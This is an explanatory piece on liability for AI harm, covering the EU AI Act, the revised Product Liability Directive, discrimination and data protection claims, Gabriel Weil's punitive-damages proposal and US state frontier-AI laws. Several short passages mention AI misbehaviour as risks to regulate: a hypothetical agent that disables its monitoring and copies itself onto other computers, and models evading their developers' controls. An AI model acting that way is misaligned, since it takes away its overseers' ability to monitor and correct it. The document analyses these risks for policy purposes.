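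The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added that chapter during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Some of the pressure for duties on upstream developers came from researchers who mostly study present harms. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and others argued in an AI Now Institute policy brief that the Act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development, not only when a company applies it. They said training data and design choices can create problems that downstream companies lack the access and resources to fix. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, also wanted upstream duties.

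In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for model makers, which they worried would hold back European developers. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed that model makers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The deal reached in December kept binding duties for all model makers, with exemptions for open models, and added stricter duties for the most capable models.

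This history shows that some people worried about discrimination, and not only those worried about catastrophe, want to regulate developers. Gebru and Kak's argument is close to the economic case for making a developer fix a flaw once instead of leaving 1,000 customers to work around it. But they got only part of what they asked for. Article 53 requires a lab to describe its model's limitations to vendors but doesn't require it to reduce a bias that the vendors will inherit, and the exception in Article 25 still lets a developer rely on a disclaimer.

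### What falls between the layers

Article 53 narrows the gap left by that disclaimer, because it still requires the lab to document its model for vendors that integrate it. The disclaimer may also be hard to use. As with Colorado's chatbot exemption, a policy like OpenAI's, which allows hiring uses with human review, probably isn't enough, because a CV-ranking tool is high-risk in Europe even if a recruiter reviews every result.

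Labs outside Europe can use a stronger disclaimer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a lab explicitly excludes EU use and a downstream company builds its model into a product for the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider of the model. A small vendor could then have to document a model it didn't train and, if the model posed systemic risk, test its safety as well. This would discourage vendors from ignoring the exclusion, but a small vendor could hardly perform these duties.

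General chatbots create a problem here, as they do in Colorado. If the retailer's recruiters use a general assistant instead of a hiring tool to compare applications, Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's intended purpose. If it does, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess software it can't inspect, perhaps without the lab's help. If it doesn't, nobody has high-risk duties, and Article 26 doesn't require the retailer to tell applicants about the system. Schnurr worries that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. But a high threshold would give the retailer a reason to choose a chatbot that nobody has tested for hiring over a tool that its vendor has tested.

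Article 25's change-of-purpose rule is even harder to apply to AI agents, because it assumes that a person or company decides what a system is for. An agent with access to a company's files and email might begin sorting job applications as one step in a broader task, even though no one chose it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the rule is poorly suited to such systems. The Act has a similar gap for catastrophic harm. A company could give a powerful model new tools and let it act unsupervised for days. If the company did no further training, the compute test wouldn't apply. Unless the agent's purpose was also high-risk, the company would have neither the provider's duties for high-risk systems nor the lab's duties for systemic risk.

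Harm can also arise from the interaction of systems that each comply. In another of Schnurr's examples, one AI system estimates surgical patients' risk, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm after an operation. The first system's provider then makes the scores more accurate with an update it had planned for. The second system's provider validated it on the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification. The hospital has to monitor both systems, but it may know too little about how either works to notice the problem in time.

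In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on Article 25. The guidelines could settle some of the questions about chatbots and modifications, but they can't change the exceptions.

### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Articles 25, 26 and 27 are among the delayed rules, so the changes to Article 25 won't affect the makers of hiring tools until December 2027.

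According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments did not delay model makers' duties. Those duties have applied since August 2025, although labs have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. For now, the Act's duties aimed at catastrophic harm are in force, but most of those aimed at discriminatory hiring tools are not. European discrimination and data protection law still applies to the retailer.

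Some tools may escape the high-risk rules for longer, because the Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. According to the 2026 regulation, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor that starts selling a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design indefinitely, and the retailers that use it would be exempt from the deployer's duties too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The exemption matters less if vendors change their tools often. But replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old model.

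### Fines, but no damages

Most duties of providers and deployers carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover if breached, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The same ceiling applies to makers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission has been able to fine since August 2, 2026. The fine for using AI in a way that the Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps," which are somewhat larger companies.

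At the 3% tier, a lab with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, and a vendor with €4 million in turnover could face one of up to €120,000. The vendor has far more duties than the lab under the high-risk rules, but its maximum fine is much smaller. Fines apply to breaches and scale with turnover rather than with the damage caused, so even the lab's maximum could be small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

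Enforcement also depends on who built the system. If a lab made its own hiring platform, as OpenAI has planned to do, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the platform. If an independent vendor made the platform, the AI Office would still supervise the model, but a national authority would supervise the platform. Employers that use either platform would normally answer to national authorities.

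A rejected applicant can complain to a regulator and, for decisions with serious effects, ask the employer to explain the AI system's role. An equality body, a public agency that deals with discrimination, can also obtain the vendor's documentation through the market regulator if its work requires it. In the Workday case, by contrast, applicants have spent years trying to get evidence through litigation. But the AI Act creates no right to damages, so an applicant who wants compensation has to sue under some other law, even if a regulator fines the vendor the maximum amount for never checking its tool for bias.

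## Who compensates people harmed by AI in the European Union?

The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, and the kind of harm largely determines which one applies. If a defective AI product injures someone or damages their property, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires the companies that built it, including upstream suppliers, to pay compensation. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a biased tool has to rely on equality law, data protection law or national tort law, and claims under these laws are mostly against the deployer.

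The directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first enter service there, from December 9, 2026. Earlier products stay under its 1985 predecessor. (As first published, the new text started a day later, so neither directive covered a product launched on December 9. The EU corrected this in May 2026.)

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the European Union's new directive, software is a product, a point lawyers used to dispute. According to the directive's recitals, the explanations that precede the binding articles, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove that a defect caused the damage.

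The victim may be able to sue:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, which also answers for defective components that it built in or agreed to;
- the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a lab whose model runs inside the product;
- a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service;
- if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative, or, if it has neither, the company that warehouses and ships the product.

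A retailer is liable only if it can't name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

A company that modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect. The AI Act is stricter, since it can make such a company responsible for the whole system's compliance.

Deployers mostly fall outside the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, concludes that using ChatGPT to draft letters to clients doesn't make a tax adviser a manufacturer. But the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that built its own AI system for dosing patients could be liable as its manufacturer.

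Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable for its defects, but a company that builds such software into a product is. A lab that publishes a model's weights as part of its business probably can't use this exemption, because supplying something for free can still be commercial.

Chatbots are harder to classify, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An app that miscalculates a drug dose looks like malfunctioning software, but a chatbot that suggests the same dose in conversation looks a bit more like the newspaper. A victim could argue that the chatbot's answer is the software's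 own behavior. That seems to be the better argument, but a developer could still contest it.

### Which losses count

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognized |
| Private property, or property used for both home and work | Yes, except the defective product itself |
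| Property used only for work | No |
| Private data | Yes, if the product destroys or corrupts it, but a leak doesn't count |
| Discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss | Not on its own |
| A company's losses | No |

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a worker can claim lost pay from a robot's manufacturer if the robot broke her arm, but she cannot claim it from the maker of a hiring tool that rejected her. If the rejection caused a medically recognized depression, she could try to claim for psychological injury. That claim might fail because the directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a court may well decide that people expect fairness from a hiring tool rather than safety.

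### What the victim has to prove

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer gains less from a list of prohibited uses than it would under Colorado's act.

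Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records, and courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. These rules might not have solved the data problem in the Workday case, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties, such as a vendor's customers, to national law, and its recitals call for courts to protect legally privileged material.

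The directive also lets the victim prove less in certain situations. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the victim has to show only that it is likely. Someone harmed by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to benefit from this rule. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

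The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act. For example, if a high-risk system lacks the logs that the Act requires, the court should presume a defect. But the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so victims will have to rely on other safety laws until then. It is unclear whether a lab's duty to reduce systemic risk counts as a product safety rule. If it does, a breach could help victims of a catastrophe prove that the model was defective.

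### What a manufacturer can argue

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they launched the product. This defense fails if the defect came from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So the defense will rarely help a company that can change its product over the internet.

A component maker has a more useful defense. It is not liable if the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from the instructions its manufacturer gave. A lab that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of companies will presumably use this defense often.

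The *development risk defense* protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available anywhere. It doesn't protect a company that failed to look. How the defense applies to AI is debatable, because researchers know that models can behave in unexpected ways but may have had no means of finding the particular behavior that hurt someone.

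Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs recourse between them. A victim who was careless, for example by ignoring a safety update, may recover less, but another party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Neither a contract nor a national law can limit the victim's claim. The new directive has no cap on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, whereas the 1985 directive let countries set one of no less than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor).

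### Which countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by December 9, 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished theirs by late summer and twelve other countries had drafts, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith. The firm had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany, one of the twelve with drafts, passed its law in parliament on October 8. Austria had consulted on a draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill there as of December 4.

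If a member state is late in writing the directive into national law, a victim can't enforce the directive itself against a company. Courts must still interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither is a good substitute for a clear claim against the company.

The national versions will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that are keeping the development risk defense, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft omits it. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this wording, since it generally bars countries from adopting stricter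 or more lenient rules.

### A robot mower injures its owner

Suppose a woman in Germany buys a robot mower in 2027. An Italian company made it, using a vision model from an American lab. After an update, the mower fails to recognize her foot and injures her. Her medical costs and lost income come to €35,000, and a German court would award another €25,000 for pain and suffering. (The case and the figures are invented.)

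The Italian company is the obvious defendant. If the lab's model was defective, she can also sue the lab and its importer or authorized representative in the EU. The shop that sold her the mower only has to tell her who supplied it.

She has to prove that she was injured and that the mower caused the injury. If the mower drove over her foot in ordinary use, the malfunction is probably obvious enough for the court to presume a defect. If the company argues that she put her foot under the blades, she can ask for the mower's logs. She doesn't need to know whether the fault was in the camera, the model or the update, because the Italian company is responsible for all of them.

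The Italian company or its insurer will therefore probably pay. Her health insurer may pay the medical bills first and take over that part of the claim. If the company and the lab are both liable and national law puts two-thirds of the cost on the lab, the company can recover €40,000 from it. The lab may answer that the company mounted the camera where tall grass blocked it, which would be a flaw in the mower's design. If a small software firm had supplied the model instead, the directive would uphold a contract in which the company waived its right of recourse. Colorado's act, by contrast, restricts contracts that shift the cost of discrimination.

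Suppose a gardening business was using the mower and ignored an alarm before the mower hit a passer-by. If the mower was defective, its manufacturer still owes the passer-by the full €60,000, even if the gardeners were 70% to blame. The passer-by could also sue the gardening business for negligence under national law. For physical harm, the directive therefore puts more of the risk on developers than dividing liability by share of blame would.

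### A bank refuses a loan

A bank refuses a €20,000 loan to a man from an ethnic minority because a vendor's tool, built on a lab's model, gave him a low score. He borrows elsewhere and pays €1,500 more in interest. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help him because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination.

EU equality law forbids racial discrimination in services offered to the public, including unjustified disparate impact. If a bank uses a vendor's AI system to reject an applicant, the bank is the obvious defendant. The applicant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and then the bank has to prove that it didn't discriminate or that the practice was justified. Those facts are hard to get because the bank and the vendor have the data on other applicants. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the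 employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it.

Discrimination claims can succeed. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man partly because of his sex and native language. The company would have given him credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop, under threat of a €100,000 fine, but the order didn't compensate him. The effect of changing one trait is fairly easy to see in a simple scoring formula, but harder to see in a machine-learning model that infers ethnicity from an address and spending habits.

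Data protection law gives the man a second route, which may reach the vendor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The vendor's liability in *Mobley v. Workday* similarly depends on how much its output influences its customers' decisions. In a 2025 case about a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data.

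If the vendor decides how to process personal data, as credit bureaus do, the man can sue it directly under the GDPR. If it processes the data on the bank's instructions, it is liable only for breaking those instructions or its own, narrower duties. Companies responsible for the same unlawful processing are each liable for the whole loss. But he has to prove that a breach of the GDPR caused his loss, and a biased score isn't automatically a breach.

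The bank would probably pay him, though it may owe little more than his €1,500. The lab probably pays nothing unless its contract with the vendor requires it to, even if the bias came from its model. General tort law might add something in France, where it covers financial loss fairly broadly, but much less in Germany, where it mostly excludes purely financial loss caused by negligence.

The Court of Justice has held that an employer that discriminates against a job applicant by sex can't escape liability by showing that it wasn't at fault, so buying a biased AI tool in good faith is a poor defense. But the Court has also let countries cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who wouldn't have gotten the job anyway, and Germany does this. For a job paying €3,000 a month, the cap is €9,000. When hundreds of people apply for one job, the cap applies to almost all of them.

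### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have covered claims against providers and deployers for any loss that national law compensates, including loss from discrimination. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but they would have received two kinds of help.

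Under the proposal, if a company refused to give someone information about a high-risk system, that person could have asked a court to order it to disclose evidence, even before suing. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Suppose the bank had carelessly fed outdated records into the scoring tool. The man would have had to prove the carelessness, show that it was reasonably likely to have affected his score, and show that the score caused the refusal. The bank would then have had to disprove the link between the old records and the score.

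The disclosure rule would probably have helped him most, because equality law already shifts the burden of proof once a claimant can show some facts. The presumption of causation would have mattered more in ordinary negligence claims, including those against vendors. Neither rule would have made anyone strictly liable.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, said that dropping it would benefit only big technology companies. The industry's argument is reasonable for physical injuries, but it doesn't address discrimination, for which neither law provides damages.

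The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. In July 2025, a study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for the Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. Parliament had asked for something similar in 2020, along with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. Victims would not have to work out which company in the chain was responsible. But the other companies would have less reason to take care unless the operator could recover money from them. An applicant rejected by an AI system would benefit only if the rule covered more than physical harm.

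### When thousands of people claim at once

Suppose a faulty update makes home batteries across Europe catch fire. Injuries, deaths and damage to homes come to €20bn, and businesses lose another €10bn. The batteries' manufacturer has €2bn, and the lab whose model controls them has €10bn. (These figures are also invented.)

The directive would make the claims easier to prove. Under the recitals, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Batteries that run identical software seem to fit this description well. Consumer organizations can also bring joint cases for many victims under separate EU rules.

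Collecting the money is harder. If both companies are liable, they can pay 60% of the €20bn. If the lab proves that the defect came from the manufacturer's design, only €2bn, or 10%, is available. The directive doesn't give injured people priority over other creditors. If the businesses also win their €10bn in negligence claims under national law, and everyone is paid in proportion to what they are owed, the two companies can pay only 40% of each claim. Home insurers that have compensated their customers can take over those claims and compete with uninsured victims for the same money.

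The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the cap on liability, but this doesn't help victims if the company has no money left, and the directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, "preferably not funded by public revenue." An industry fund could cover part of the shortfall, though companies would have to pay into it before a disaster.

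The development risk defense could help a manufacturer most in this kind of case. A company can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect after thousands of ordinary accidents, but it might after an unprecedented failure. If a court accepted that argument for the batteries, the victims would get nothing under the directive, however much money the companies had. Finland would not allow the defense if its draft law passes.

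An attacker might use a general-purpose model to help shut down a power grid. The attacker's involvement wouldn't reduce the lab's liability if the model was defective, but victims would first have to show that a model which helps an attacker lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive's recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a product's security flaw, which differs somewhat from a model doing what its user asked. If the victims succeeded, the directive would cover deaths, injuries and damage to private property, but the grid operator and the factories that lost power would need another basis for their claims.

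## Why do laws and proposals on catastrophic harm aim at the model developer?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic AI harm, and all three put the duties on the company that trained the model. New York's law doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and neither do the other two. A power company that lets a model run part of its grid has no duties under these laws, even if its own carelessness could cause a blackout. (The statutes use "deploy" to mean releasing a model to others, which is something the model maker does.)

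### The case for making the developer responsible

The developer chooses the training data, decides which dangerous abilities to test for, adds the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. A deployer that rents the model over the internet can do none of this, and it sees only the test results that the developer shares. This is a strong reason to give the developer duties, but it doesn't show that the deployer should have none. A power company that deploys a model, for example, decides which switches the model can operate and whether a person has to approve its actions, and those may be the most effective precautions available.

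A flaw in a model also reaches every product built on it, so one fix by the developer can be cheaper than many separate precautions by deployers, as in the example of the tool with 1,000 deployers. But the same is true of a biased model, and hiring law still holds the employer primarily responsible.

An attacker can choose which vendor's product to misuse, so a single vendor that fails to block requests for help with a weapon puts everyone at risk, whereas a vendor with a biased tool harms its own customers' applicants. Suppose 1,000 vendors build on a model that will give help with a weapon, and each has a 99% chance of blocking an attacker's request. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 block it is about 1 in 23,000. Safeguards in the model itself therefore matter more against catastrophic misuse than against bias.

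Most deployers also couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and a company that can't pay has less reason to prevent one. But ability to pay depends on the particular company rather than its role. A large bank may be far richer than the start-up whose model it uses, and even a rich developer couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes.

Another reason is that suing the person most to blame may achieve little. Someone who uses a model to attack a city may be dead, in prison or impossible to identify, and the threat of damages is unlikely to have deterred them. The law then has to target companies that could have made the attack harder. These include the developer, but also companies such as a grid operator that left its systems unpatched or a laboratory supplier that sold the attacker materials.

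The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have taken a small step in this direction. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

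The reason hardest to rebut is that harm can occur before a model is released. A lab may use a new model internally to write code or run experiments, and the model could evade the lab's controls or a thief could copy it. No deployer exists at that stage, so a law that regulated only deployers would not cover these risks. All three state laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

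### Two objections to upstream rules

Critics of rules on developers argue that a general-purpose model is a tool, and that the law should regulate what people do with it. France, Germany and Italy took this position during the negotiations on the EU AI Act. This approach works well when a lawful business chooses a dangerous use, as the power company does, but badly when the user is a criminal, who is already breaking the law, or when an AI agent does something that nobody chose. The objection supports adding duties on deployers more than it supports removing the developer's duties.

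The other objection is that if developers that publish their models' weights were liable for every later version, they would be responsible for things they can't stop. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall them.

SB 1047 dealt with this only partly. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. A company that trained a model further became the developer of the result if the training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10m. Below that threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model didn't cause or materially enable critical harms.

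But the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10m. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $1,000, the case that critics and supporters worried about most. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake. The developer would still have had to consider such changes when testing the model before release.

The best reply to the objection is that the developer decides whether to publish the model. It can't supervise the copies, but it can assess beforehand what a capable stranger could do with them. Making it liable for foreseeable misuse would stop some labs from publishing weights, and researchers and small companies would lose access to those models. Whether that loss is justified depends on how dangerous the model is, so a rule based on the risk of each release makes more sense than a blanket exemption.

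### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks AI developers should have to pay for much more harm than current law requires. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that American tort law is not set up to handle this risk, because most of the expected harm comes from events so severe that nobody could compensate the victims. In a summary for a general audience, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because courts can rarely award *punitive damages*, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss.

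Weil proposes strict liability, which American law already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities. These are uncommon activities that can create large risks even when the people doing them are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

The comparison with dynamite fits developers better than deployers. Few companies train frontier models, but using a chatbot at work is ordinary, so a court would struggle to call it uncommon. A court might also hesitate to apply the comparison to developers, since nearly everything people do with a frontier model is harmless, which isn't true of dynamite.

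Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, but they still can't collect more than the developer has. The developer in the earlier example has $50bn and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1tn catastrophe, so it expects to pay only $50m of the $1bn expected loss. The punitive damages in Weil's proposal are meant to cover the other $950m.

They would do so by charging the developer after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that it can pay for and that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent disables its monitoring, copies itself to other computers and does $1m of damage before engineers stop it. A simple way to set the punitive damages (not Weil's own formula) is

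*D* = *p*(*H* − *A*) / *q*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* is its cost, *A* is what the developer could pay, and *q* is the chance of a near miss. If *q* is 10%, *D* is $9.5bn. The developer now expects to pay about $950m for near misses and $50m for the catastrophe, which together equal the whole expected loss. A $200m safeguard that halves both chances would save it about $500m, so it buys the safeguard. Under strict liability alone, the same safeguard saved it only $25m.

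The scheme depends on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. If they don't, a developer could spend the $200m on a patch that prevents small, visible accidents but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The developer would save about $475m in expected damages, and the public would lose the warning those accidents would have given.

Weil acknowledges this risk in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He replies that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the actual injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. An agent that escaped its controls could then lead to an enormous award, while a chatbot that gave one patient bad advice might lead to none. The rule is sensible, but a court would have to decide how closely the two risks are linked, probably after hearing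 experts who disagree.

Near misses also have to be fairly common. In the example, if the chance of a near miss were below 1.9% (19 times the chance of the catastrophe), the award would exceed the developer's $50bn. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, the developer pays nothing extra beforehand. Weil's proposal also includes compulsory insurance, which would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance helps because the developer pays premiums even if nothing has gone wrong.

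The award also depends on the jury's estimate of *p*, the chance of catastrophe. It is $950m if the jury puts *p* at 0.01% and $95bn if it puts *p* at 1%. Informed people disagree about AI risk by at least that much, and critics can reasonably doubt that a jury should choose the figure.

Regulators and insurers also have to guess at the risk, and refusing to put a price on it amounts to pricing it at zero. But much of the appeal of strict liability was that courts wouldn't have to evaluate difficult technical questions, and Weil's punitive damages require them to price the risk, which is harder.

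Constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will satisfy due process. The award in the example is 9,500 times the $1m of damage. In 2007, the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people who aren't part of the case. An award this large would be very hard to defend on appeal, though not impossible, because courts can consider how much harm the conduct could have caused.

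Supporters of developer liability disagree about how much to rely on it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. He also thinks that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposals' political feasibility.

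This seems too dismissive, since someone who takes the risk very seriously could still worry that the first accident will be the catastrophe itself. Damages for near misses are most useful when smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. When none do, requiring a safeguard in advance has a clear advantage over damages, if the regulator knows which safeguard to require.

### What the statutes require

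None of the three state laws that followed SB 1047 adopts Weil's approach. SB 1047 came closer, because it would have held a developer responsible for how dangerous its model was. The three laws are the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

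| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100m | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500m in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in property damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
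| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
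| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation |

SB 1047's duty of care resembled the one in negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

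The penalty would have applied to violations that injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100m in computing power, the limit was $10m for a first violation and $30m for a later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages, though the bill didn't specify whether victims would receive the money. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability under it to the developer's customers.

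SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care. A *large frontier developer*, meaning one that had more than $500m in revenue the previous year, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The catastrophic risks it covers involve a model that:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
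- evades the control of its developer or user.

Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers to implement safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that removed this duty, and she signed it in March 2026. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislature had made a similar cut to SB 53, which at one point had a maximum penalty of $10m, according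 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

From 2028, the Illinois act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

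The thresholds leave out some dangerous models. All three laws exclude a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is, unless additional training by its developer brings the total above that number. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

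### What the laws in force punish

The three laws penalize large developers for four main kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following their own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to get an audit, but none of the three laws lists causing a catastrophe as a violation.

Suppose a lab publishes an honest framework, follows it, releases a model that helps an attacker kill 1,000 people, and reports the incident on time. The lab would owe no penalty under any of the three laws. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the lab should not have released the model.

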